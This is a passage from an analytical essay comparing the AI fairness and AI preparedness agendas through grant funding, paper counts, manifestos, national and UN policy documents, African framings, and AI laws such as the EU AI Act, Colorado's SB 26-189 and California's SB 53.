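| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
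| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Humanity AI, all members | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | More than $18 million announced in May 2026 | Grants to 12 organisations and an open call |

The $1 billion and $100 million figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that the preparedness agenda now receives ten times as much. Humanity AI covers far more than the fairness agenda. Its "security" area includes driverless cars as well as automated decisions about credit and lending, and other money will go to artists' rights and schools. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, each member only has to make grants in at least one of the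 five areas. A foundation could meet that condition without funding any work on discrimination.

It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is extra, because the members promised "new investments" without giving a baseline, and much of the money will pass through their separate grant programmes. The pooled fund is easier to track. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the fund gave $8 million to its first 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for an open call. Humanity AI (2026) opened that call in September to community-led projects on education, work and the arts. A group that audits hiring software might qualify under "work", but one that audits sentencing programs would struggle to.

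Coefficient Giving's 2026 total counts commitments, some of which last for years, so the organisations it funds will spend part of the money later. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting organisation Epoch AI $68 million over three. Biosecurity is a separate item, at more than $150 million so far this year, although much of that work would also help against a pandemic engineered with AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a similar figure, over $1 billion, but that is the amount it directed across all its causes in 2025.

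Other donors also fund safety, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which lists such donors, counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants because its author doesn't know the total of the private ones. Humanity AI's budget also leaves out some of what its members give to organisations that work on bias, such as the Ford Foundation's earlier grants to the Algorithmic Justice League.

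A broad definition can greatly change either total. In October the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, art or journalism and want to explore uses of AI. Boston 25 News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* reported that the Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers. The Gates money pays for useful applications of AI in poorer countries, which fits the global justice framing, and little of it is likely to help a rejected job applicant. If it were counted as spending on "present concerns", though, the two sides would look about equal.

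Philanthropic grants are the best-documented funding for either agenda, but they are only part of it. No reliable total seems to exist for what companies or governments spend. Company spending is hard to divide between the two agendas because training a chatbot to refuse certain requests may be meant to prevent a bioweapon, an insult or bad publicity, and the same engineers often work on all three. Governments publish budgets for their AI safety institutes, but an equality regulator's budget covers discrimination by managers as well as by software.

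### Growth in one field and loss in the other

Ethics papers fell from 90% of all ethics and safety papers in 2020 to 49% in 2025, as calculated from Silva and Oduro's counts. But the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled in that time, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety papers could increase without ethics papers decreasing, because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Silva and Oduro's view that safety has overshadowed ethics has more support at the general machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics papers fell to 4.2% of accepted papers. Those conferences still published 836 ethics papers in 2025, more than twice as many as all ten conferences published in 2020.

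AI ethics might still have grown faster without AI safety. As for grants, Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and says it is expanding both. If it stopped funding AI safety, those causes would be more likely to benefit than research on biased software. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have separate endowments and priorities, and they announced Humanity AI in a year when Coefficient Giving's safety funding more than doubled. The two sets of donors therefore don't seem to draw on the same money, although a new donor choosing a first cause could still be drawn to the more alarming one.

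Competition for people between the two fields is more plausible. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries, and it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to establish an institute to attract leading mathematicians to AI safety. A doctoral student who could work on either fairness or interpretability may well choose the field with more jobs. Total counts would not show this as long as enough newcomers replaced those who left.

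Researchers could look for displacement by following individuals. Roytburg and Miller have the names and dates needed to see how many authors who wrote about ethics in 2020 had moved to safety by 2025, and how many had moved the other way. Researchers could then ask those who switched why. They could also check whether fewer students took up fairness research at universities that received large safety grants than at similar universities that did not. If so, that would be much better evidence of displacement than any comparison of totals.

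## Studies of policy documents: national performance and global justice

Counts of papers and grants show only how much work each agenda attracts. To learn what governments hope to gain from AI and who they think should benefit, researchers read national strategies, manifestos and replies to public consultations, and ask what future the writers took for granted. Many use the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff developed with Sang-Hyun Kim. An imaginary must be shared and have institutional backing, so an investor's manifesto becomes part of one only once other people adopt it and organisations start to follow it.

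### How researchers read a strategy

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) quote a German technology strategy from 2018. According to the strategy, the winners of digitalisation would be those who open up new markets early and quickly set their own standards. A researcher would ask who acts in this prediction (companies), what the danger is (arriving late), who is missing (for example, a job applicant rejected by a program) and which options are ruled out (for example, waiting).

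A reading like this can show that a text contains an assumption, that texts from different countries share it, or that a subject never comes up. It can't show that the writers believed what they wrote, because they also had to please investors and the finance ministry. To show that the text led to a law, researchers would have to compare successive drafts and interview the people who wrote them. The findings also depend on which texts the researcher chose and what she was looking for.

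Consultation replies contain more disagreement than official strategies do. Bakiner's study of 302 replies to the European Union's draft AI Act, summarised in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), found that respondents disagreed about what AI is, how far law can or should guide technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific debates. But only people with enough time and staff send replies. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey drew on their experience of taking part in British and Canadian consultations. They found that hype and a sense of inevitability came to dominate, and they were ambivalent about what experts contribute by participating.

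### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three groups by reading one text from each. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, represented people who warn of existential risk. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represented the accelerationists, and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, represented critical scholars. They asked the same questions of each text under four headings.

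| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity unless governments stop its development | Growth without limit, with stagnation as the danger | Communities shape technology and can refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI laboratories don't take the danger seriously | Markets reward people who build things, and regulators get in the way | Care, shared authorship and redistribution of resources |
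| Science and technology | AI takes over research and moves beyond human understanding | More technology can solve any material problem | Research is political and should follow community needs |
| Who can change the outcome | Governments, through a worldwide "off switch" | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Marginalised people organising from below |

Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each presents one future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They say this even of DAIR, whose researchers explicitly reject the idea that technology follows a set path, because DAIR expects AI to reproduce existing inequality unless communities resist.

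This seems too broad a use of the word. A doctor who warns a smoker that he will fall ill unless he quits believes the smoker can quit. The finding is more persuasive for MIRI, which offers a single remedy and treats disaster as almost certain without it. DAIR's text is largely about how to run research fairly, for example by paying participants, and it contains few predictions.

The findings also depend on the choice of texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot and chose prominent organisations, but MIRI is at one end of the preparedness agenda. If they had chosen Dario Amodei's plan for pacing development, they would have found a wider set of remedies and a company that intends to keep building AI.

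Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in law. The AI Act sorts systems into risk categories beforehand, which in their view assumes that officials can foresee risks and that those risks will stay stable. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which treats more computing power as more dangerous. Both criticisms identify real weaknesses, but any law needs categories or thresholds to define what it covers, and legislators can revise them. It is also unclear how the manifestos might have influenced these rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

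Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend instead that governments collect cases of harm, test policies on a small scale, revise them, and give injured people better ways to complain and obtain compensation. This approach suits hiring software better than catastrophic risk. Nuclear regulators learned from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but people who fear losing control of AI expect no chance to learn from a first failure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this fear and leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds.

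Some critics use policy documents to support the distraction claim. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls talk of superintelligence a strategy for power and says that political energy now gathers around hypothetical future systems. He cites Biden's order, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Act as examples. Yet he notes that the order mentions discrimination and labour, and that the AI Act tries to regulate present harms and devotes "a section" to systemic risks. The order and the Act therefore cover both agendas, which is not evidence that one displaced the other.

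### How governments turn an uncertain future into a national task

Bareis and Katzenbach examined 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including strategies, a presidential speech and the record of a White House summit. They found nearly the same argument in all four countries, despite their very different political systems.

Leaders first present AI as inevitable, either as a break with everything that came before or as the next step in a proud national history. One American official, for example, placed AI in a line that included American oil and medicine. Leaders then argue that AI is necessary by pointing to rivals. The Chinese government called it "a new focus of international competition", and the Pentagon warned that failing to adopt it would erode alliances and prosperity. Finally, they describe the outcome as uncertain, with both hopes and dangers, and offer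 themselves as the people to manage it.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the last step fits badly with the first, since a president has little to decide if AI will spread through society whatever anyone does. But the combination is politically useful. Because AI is supposedly inevitable, nobody has to defend adopting it, and because its effects are uncertain, leaders can still claim credit for directing it.

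What the governments wanted to do with AI differed much more.

| Country | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Germany | Better manufacturing under the label "AI made in Germany", with ethical commitments such as self-determination |
| France | Progress for humanity in medicine and clean transport, with France as a moral leader |
| United States | Stronger industry and better-off workers, through free markets and fewer barriers |
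| China | Higher living standards and social stability, partly through systems that monitor and predict people's behaviour |

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions help bring about the futures they describe. A government that has promised much and spent heavily finds it embarrassing and expensive to turn back, and companies and researchers plan around the money. They call this "lock-in" and present it as a possibility. They can't confirm it because they analysed rhetoric and did not follow the spending. They also observe that governments revise or abandon strategies, as the United States did after the 2016 election.

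Four countries are a small share of those with AI strategies, which number at least 70 according to Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly*. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe two other countries with a similar emphasis on performance. Brazilian policymakers treat AI as a precondition for economic progress, and the Russian government treats it as a strategic asset that should not depend on Western platforms.

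Official strategies also hide disagreement within a country. Communication researchers interviewed 40 experts on AI in Germany, the United States and China. The idea of an AI race was among the dominant accounts in all three countries, but it always competed with others. Many academics and campaigners in Germany and the United States preferred to call AI a tool, to keep people responsible for how they use it. Large American companies presented AI as the key technology of the future and wanted to lead its regulation. Chinese interviewees hoped AI would help with inequality, crime and an ageing population, but complained that investors chased quick returns. No Chinese journalists or campaigners took part, so the Chinese interviews probably miss some of the criticism.

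People in all three countries feared falling behind. Americans worried that China would overtake them, while Chinese interviewees asked why their country had produced nothing like ChatGPT. The three countries can't all be falling behind each other, so an official's fear of falling behind is poor evidence that the country is.

### Two framings across two time horizons

Both the national performance framing and the global justice framing can accompany concern about present harms or about a future catastrophe, as four documents illustrate. The two framings therefore don't correspond to the fairness and preparedness agendas.

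| | National performance | Global justice |
|---|---|---|
| **Present harms** | The EU's AI Act, in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which claims a share of AI's benefits for a poorer continent |
| **Future catastrophe** | Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the federal government | MIRI's *The Problem*, which calls for an international halt on behalf of all humanity |

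The purpose of an anti-discrimination rule is justice between people in the same society, but whether it belongs under national performance depends on how its supporters defend it. Some of the German interviewees described European rules and values as a competitive advantage that would keep Europe relevant in the world market. An official who supports a rule for that reason may drop it once it becomes a disadvantage, but an official who believes that applicants have a right to fair treatment has a reason to keep it even if it slows some companies down.

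*The Problem* also fits its category only partly. MIRI wants to protect everyone, but an appeal to humanity doesn't settle who would control the off switch or pay for the halt. Oldenburg and Papyshev think MIRI's solution favours experts and central coordination. Depending on its terms, a halt could also give a permanent advantage to the countries that already have the most powerful systems. Anyone who judges policy by global justice would want to know those terms before agreeing to a halt.

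The final version of the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* is also written on behalf of everyone but gives more attention to distribution. It has sections on gaps in representation and a global fund for AI, as well as on a possible international agency. It would be hard to assign to one row of the table because it covers both time horizons.

### What readiness rankings measure

Consultants and scholars have quantified the idea of a race by comparing countries' "AI readiness" or "AI competitiveness". Bareis and Katzenbach cite examples from 2018 and 2019. A typical method is to choose several indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them and add them up. The choice of indicators can determine which country ranks first, as an example with three invented countries shows.

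| | Computing power | Skilled staff | Redress for people harmed | Average of first two | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 85 | 60 |
| Country B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| Country C | 30 | 40 | 90 | 35 | 53 |

Country A leads comfortably if the index covers only computing power and staff. If the index gives redress equal weight, country B overtakes it. This change in the index alone gives a minister in country A who wants to defend her record a reason to fund a complaints office as well as a data centre.

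Ranking also makes countries compete over an aim they share. All three countries could double their skilled workforce and be better off, yet their order might stay the same, and a government that had promised to reach first place would appear to have failed. A national average does not show who gained. A bank could raise the average by using software that makes it far more productive but wrongly rejects some of its customers.

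Similarly, an index of capacity does not measure preparedness. The breach of Hugging Face in July would not have lowered the United States' score for computing power or talent, and a slower, safer release could even have reduced its lead on an index that counts powerful models.

Other measures cover more of what people care about. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) starts from human rights, including those of children and people with disabilities. The UN Foundation (2026) assesses AI against the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030. It groups them into growth, poverty and inequality; public services; governance, privacy and safety; and resources and the environment. However, a score for rights can also mislead if it gives a country credit for a law that nobody enforces.

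Ownership is also easy to overlook. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, points out that a country can build data centres through its own companies and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. Such a country would rise in an index that counts data centres, even though its government had gained little control.

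### How UN bodies write about adoption

McNeil's example is part of a wider criticism of the United Nations. He studied what UN bodies have written about AI governance since 2019 and concluded that they consistently treat adopting AI as a condition of development. They favour private investment, the movement of data across borders, and programmes that spread AI in poorer countries. In his account, UN officials mainly ask how more countries can join the AI economy and manage the risks, because they regard the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary.

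McNeil finds the same tension in the July 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel. The panel warns that a handful of companies in a few countries control computing power, data and talent, but it also wants AI to spread quickly. It proposes a global fund, but McNeil objects that if the large technology companies contribute computing time, models and training to it, poorer countries will gain access while the companies keep control. He credits the panel with discussing economic power more directly than earlier UN documents did.

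Criticism of companies seems to drop out between expert advice and the text that governments agree on. UN advisers had warned about concentration in 2023, but McNeil found little of this in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* similarly criticised the negotiations as a return to market-led digitalisation.

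Companies may also influence the wording earlier on. McNeil's *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance* gives the example of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where technology companies join expert groups and respond to consultations. McNeil argues that the companies use the language of rights to promote flexible rules. Taking part gives them a chance to influence the outcome, but only drafts or interviews could show which sentences they changed.

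Other UN texts support McNeil's reading to varying degrees. The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, fits it well because it made progress on the Sustainable Development Goals a key measure of success. The advice of UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, that governments use partnerships with private companies to build digital infrastructure also fits well. But UNCTAD (2025) also warned, in a policy brief, that private priorities may diverge from the public interest and lead to worse outcomes for societies, for instance because AI tends to replace workers instead of assisting them. And the UN Chief Executives Board (2024) opened its white paper on AI governance by mentioning leaders' existential concerns about AI.

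*Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024) used a language model to label passages in UN texts on AI and found different themes: a growing emphasis on involving many groups in governance, a shift in security from international law towards national sovereignty, and a link between economic policy and gender equality. McNeil was asking about economic power, so these results don't refute McNeil's findings. They show how much a document study depends on its question, and why it would help to have several people classify the same passages.

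Governments can also use the language of global justice for national purposes. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, found that China's statements in 2024 and 2025 relied on broad principles that suit many political systems. They argue that the ambiguity is deliberate because it limits outside scrutiny and leaves Beijing free to act as it likes at home. The wording is compatible with that motive, but diplomats also choose vague language because they need many countries to agree. The president of the General Assembly, asked how poorer countries could get more than a token seat, replied that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

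### African accounts of AI

Researchers who write about a race between great powers often leave out other countries. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a review of earlier literature, found that writers on AI and geopolitics had described Africa as a "battleground" for China and the United States but rarely discussed what African countries wanted. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability* adds that a state with limited capacity is often left to choose which bloc's approach to adopt, as if that were the only decision open to it.

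African policymakers and writers have put forward many aims of their own. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke distinguish eight of these aims in *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, published in Africa Is Country.

| Frame | How its supporters see AI | What they tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| African renaissance | A way to skip stages of industrialisation | Debt, dependence and unequal ownership |
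| Vulnerability | A source of surveillance, bias and exclusion | Africans' own power to shape technology |
| Anti-colonial | A system that extracts data, minerals and cheap labour | Differences within Africa and room to negotiate |
| Sovereignty | A question of who controls infrastructure and rules | States' reliance on foreign clouds and consultants |
| Ubuntu | A test of how people live together in a community | Who owns the infrastructure and sets standards |
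| Linguistic justice | Tools that should work in Yoruba, Wolof or Zulu | Foreign ownership of those tools |
| Market pragmatism | A business that needs common rules across borders | Labour, ownership and democratic control |
| Frugal innovation | Cheap tools that work offline | The need for public investment |

Several of these aims appear in official documents. Nyamnjoh and Timcke find the promise of renaissance in the African Union's strategy, sovereignty in South Africa's policy on data and cloud computing, and market pragmatism in the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area. These aims also support one another. For example, a government may use anti-colonial arguments to demand control over data, then seek foreign investors to pay for the data centres.

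The anti-colonial frame is the most direct challenge to the idea behind readiness rankings that countries are still waiting to enter the AI economy. If African workers label data and African mines supply minerals for AI, the continent is already part of that economy, on poor terms. Training more engineers would raise a country's readiness score but might do little to improve those terms.

None of the eight frames is mainly about loss of control or an epidemic engineered with AI. The vulnerability frame comes closest to a concern with risk, but it deals with surveillance, bias and exclusion, much like the fairness agenda. This doesn't show that Africans are unconcerned about catastrophe. Nyamnjoh and Timcke wrote an interpretive essay and did not count how often each frame occurs. A pandemic or an attack on a hospital could also do even more damage where public services are already short of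 money.

### Growth and access as demands of justice

A supporter of faster adoption can reply to McNeil that poor countries need growth, and that achieving it is itself a matter of justice. The Global Digital Compact treats the right to development as a human right that AI governance should advance. A rule against biased diagnostic programs does little for a patient whose nearest clinic has neither such a program nor a doctor. The UN's advisers feared that AI's benefits might go only to "a club of the rich".

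Researchers and developers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, to train models in local languages, according to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026). That is less than one GPU for every 1.5 million people, while big technology companies are installing millions of them.

The reply is strong against anyone who would keep AI out of poorer countries. It also means that the same growth target can fit either framing. A rich government that promises growth in order to stay ahead of China is judging AI by national performance, while a poor government that wants growth so that its citizens can have what others already have is making a claim of justice against an unequal world. The poor government can still fail its own people if the gains go to a few companies in the capital, so it would need to show who benefits as well as how much the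 economy grows.

The need for access does not settle McNeil's question about control either. He regards spreading AI and breaking up concentrated power as different objectives, but how far they conflict depends on the terms of access. A foreign company that rents a model to a health ministry can raise the price or withdraw the service. If the ministry can instead download an open model and run it locally, it can keep using the model whatever the developer decides, though it still has to buy chips. UNCTAD recommends open data, open-source tools and shared international hubs, which would give governments more access that developers cannot withdraw.

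The same argument applies to proposals to slow AI down. A country with almost no computing power has done little to create the risk of a catastrophe, but it could suffer from one. It could also lose from a pause that kept useful tools from its clinics and schools. Negotiators could reduce this conflict between safety and access by limiting the training of more powerful models while helping poorer countries use existing ones that have passed safety tests.

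## Laws on automated decisions and laws on frontier models

Unlike a government strategy, which need not bind anyone, a statute must specify who has to do what, by when, and who can punish them if they don't. Legislators have written two different kinds of AI statute, one for organisations that use software to make important decisions about people and one for companies that train unusually powerful models, regardless of how customers later use them. Two American state laws illustrate the difference.

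| | Automated decisions: Colorado's SB 26-189 | Frontier models: California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Software influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, education, insurance, health care or public services | A developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Who bears it | Software developers and the businesses that use their products | The developer, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
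| What they must do | Give notice, explain bad outcomes, correct wrong data, offer human review | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk, report serious incidents |
| When | Before and after each decision | Before release and after an incident |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Colorado's law covers far more organisations than California's, because only a few companies in the world train models large enough for California's to apply. A Denver landlord who scores prospective tenants may have duties under Colorado's law. National Law Review (2026) advises that frontier laws generally won't directly bind businesses that only use AI tools, though they may affect those businesses' contracts with suppliers.

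A company can fall under both laws on automated decisions and laws on frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI trains frontier models, and it told a court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that employers can use its chatbot Grok to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up lending decisions.

### A bank and a frontier model under the EU's AI Act

The European Union put both kinds of rule into one statute, the AI Act of 2024. Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting fraud, so the vendor and the bank both have duties:

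1. The vendor sets up a process for finding and reducing risks, checks its data for bias, documents how the program works and designs it so that a person can oversee it.
2. The vendor assesses its own compliance and registers the program in an EU database. For credit scoring, no outside body has to check the assessment.
3. Before using the program for the first time, the bank assesses how it could affect applicants' fundamental rights.
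4. The bank then assigns trained staff to oversee the program, keeps its logs for at least six months and tells applicants about it.
5. A rejected applicant can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the program's role.

The national financial supervisor normally enforces these duties. Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under strict conditions, the vendor may also use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. The auditors of the American lending platform had to estimate ethnic origin.

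Rules for frontier models depend first on the computing used to train them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This model would exceed the EU's threshold but fall far below California's.

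The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less dangerous than one would expect from its size. If the Commission rejects that argument, the developer has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and can impose fines on the same scale as the bank's.

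The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights, so a model that discriminated across much of the economy might pose one. But developers who sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice must always examine four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them, though developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

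In July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
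| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission can therefore already fine the developer of a new frontier model, while the bank has until December 2027 to comply. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and that simpler rules would cut costs and make European companies more competitive.

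Equality law still gives the bank's applicants some protection in the meantime. Data protection law can also help them, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under that law if lenders rely on it heavily.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado passed the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, four weeks after Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it. The law required developers and deployers (the businesses using a system) to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, official summary of *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

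Under the law, a court would also presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed the system every year, and let people correct their data and appeal. The attorney general could still try to prove that the deployer had been careless. A deployer that found its system had discriminated was expected to report this to the attorney general within 90 days.

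In effect, businesses had to look for disparities between groups. An employer couldn't easily claim to have taken reasonable care if it had never compared how often its hiring tool passed women and men.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with an unusual written warning that it could create "a complex compliance regime" and hold back innovation in the state. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself announced they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay it until 2027, and in August Weiser called the law "really problematic", according to xAI's complaint. xAI had an interest in collecting such remarks, but they come from public letters and a news report.

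That August, Rodriguez tried to rewrite the law in a special session. Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) reported that the parties failed to agree for the second time, so he removed everything from his bill except a delay of the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026. The delay relieved business and technology groups, as well as education officials, whose institutions would also have had to comply.

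### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block the law. It made four main constitutional arguments:

- Free speech: the duty to prevent discrimination would force xAI to change what Grok says about contested subjects such as racial justice.
- Interstate commerce: the law would apply wherever AI affected a Colorado resident, even though xAI has no offices in the state.
- Due process: terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague.
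- Equal protection: the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Its lawyers argued that systems inevitably produce some disparities, so businesses afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex to remove them. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

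The legal argument has some merit. As the COMPAS figures showed, equalising an error rate between two groups can mean treating people with the same score differently. But Colorado's law required reasonable care, not equal results, and its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. A business could also reduce a disparity without adjusting anyone's score by race, as the health-care company did when it started predicting illness as well as cost.

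No court has decided who is right. Colorado didn't oppose the government's request to join, and all sides asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April, in an order reproduced in full in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The order bars the attorney general from investigating, or enforcing the law against, any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. It also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

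### What Colorado dropped and kept

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. A task force convened by the governor had spent the previous six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats, so the lawsuit didn't start the process, though it probably helped the bill pass.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
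| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Defence for following a recognised safety framework | Yes | No |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a bad outcome | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Suppose an employer in Denver rejects an applicant in January 2027 because a program ranked her near the bottom. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the employer must have told her that it uses such a program, though a prominent link on the application page is enough notice. Within 30 days of the decision, the employer must explain in plain language what part the program played. She can then ask for the program's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of personal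 data it used.

She can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not the score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the program and doesn't simply defer to it. Under the rules the state adopted in November, an employer that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable has to support that claim with specific evidence.

None of this shows her whether the program rejects women more often than men. She can't work that out from one explanation, and this law no longer requires the employer to check. The pymetrics audit found disparities only by comparing many applications for the same position. The 2026 law is therefore much more useful against mistakes about one person than against the group disparities that Colorado first set out to prevent.

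The Colorado law does help people who sue. Developers and deployers can each be liable under the state's existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, and neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. This settles, under Colorado law, part of what Derek Mobley has to establish under federal law in his case against Workday. Businesses must also keep records for three years, and a court could order them to produce those records.

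Public enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a problem before suing, though not if the violation was deliberate or repeated. For the first year, legislators gave his department $46,190 and assumed it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees to oversee employers, lenders, landlords and colleges across the state.

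The law also has large exemptions. Most health-care organisations are exempt except when they act as employers, so it probably wouldn't cover a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited. The statute lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the attorney general's department believes it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If so, it wouldn't help a claimant whose benefits were wrongly cut off by a state agency's own program.

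Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules become final 20 days after publication, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI has 28 days from final adoption to ask for an injunction, a period that ends on 17 December if it began on 19 November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that xAI may not file at all, in which case no ruling would start the 14-day count and Weiser would presumably have to ask the court to lift the order.

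The order permanently blocks enforcement against violations that occur before the cut-off. If the court ruled in March, for example, the attorney general could never pursue an employer for ignoring the law in January. If xAI continues its lawsuit, it will have to change its argument. The new law contains no duty to prevent discrimination and no exemption for diversity programmes, so the equal protection claim has lost its main target. xAI could still object to the compulsory notices, but American courts often allow states to require plain factual disclosures.

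### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 1047, a preparedness bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", write a safety plan before training, and be able to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections used an idea from the fairness agenda. He said the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

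A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. The table gives the version the legislature first passed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Money | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Computing costs over $100 million |
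| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Central duty | Reasonable care | Publish and follow a safety framework | Safety plan, and no release at an unreasonable risk |

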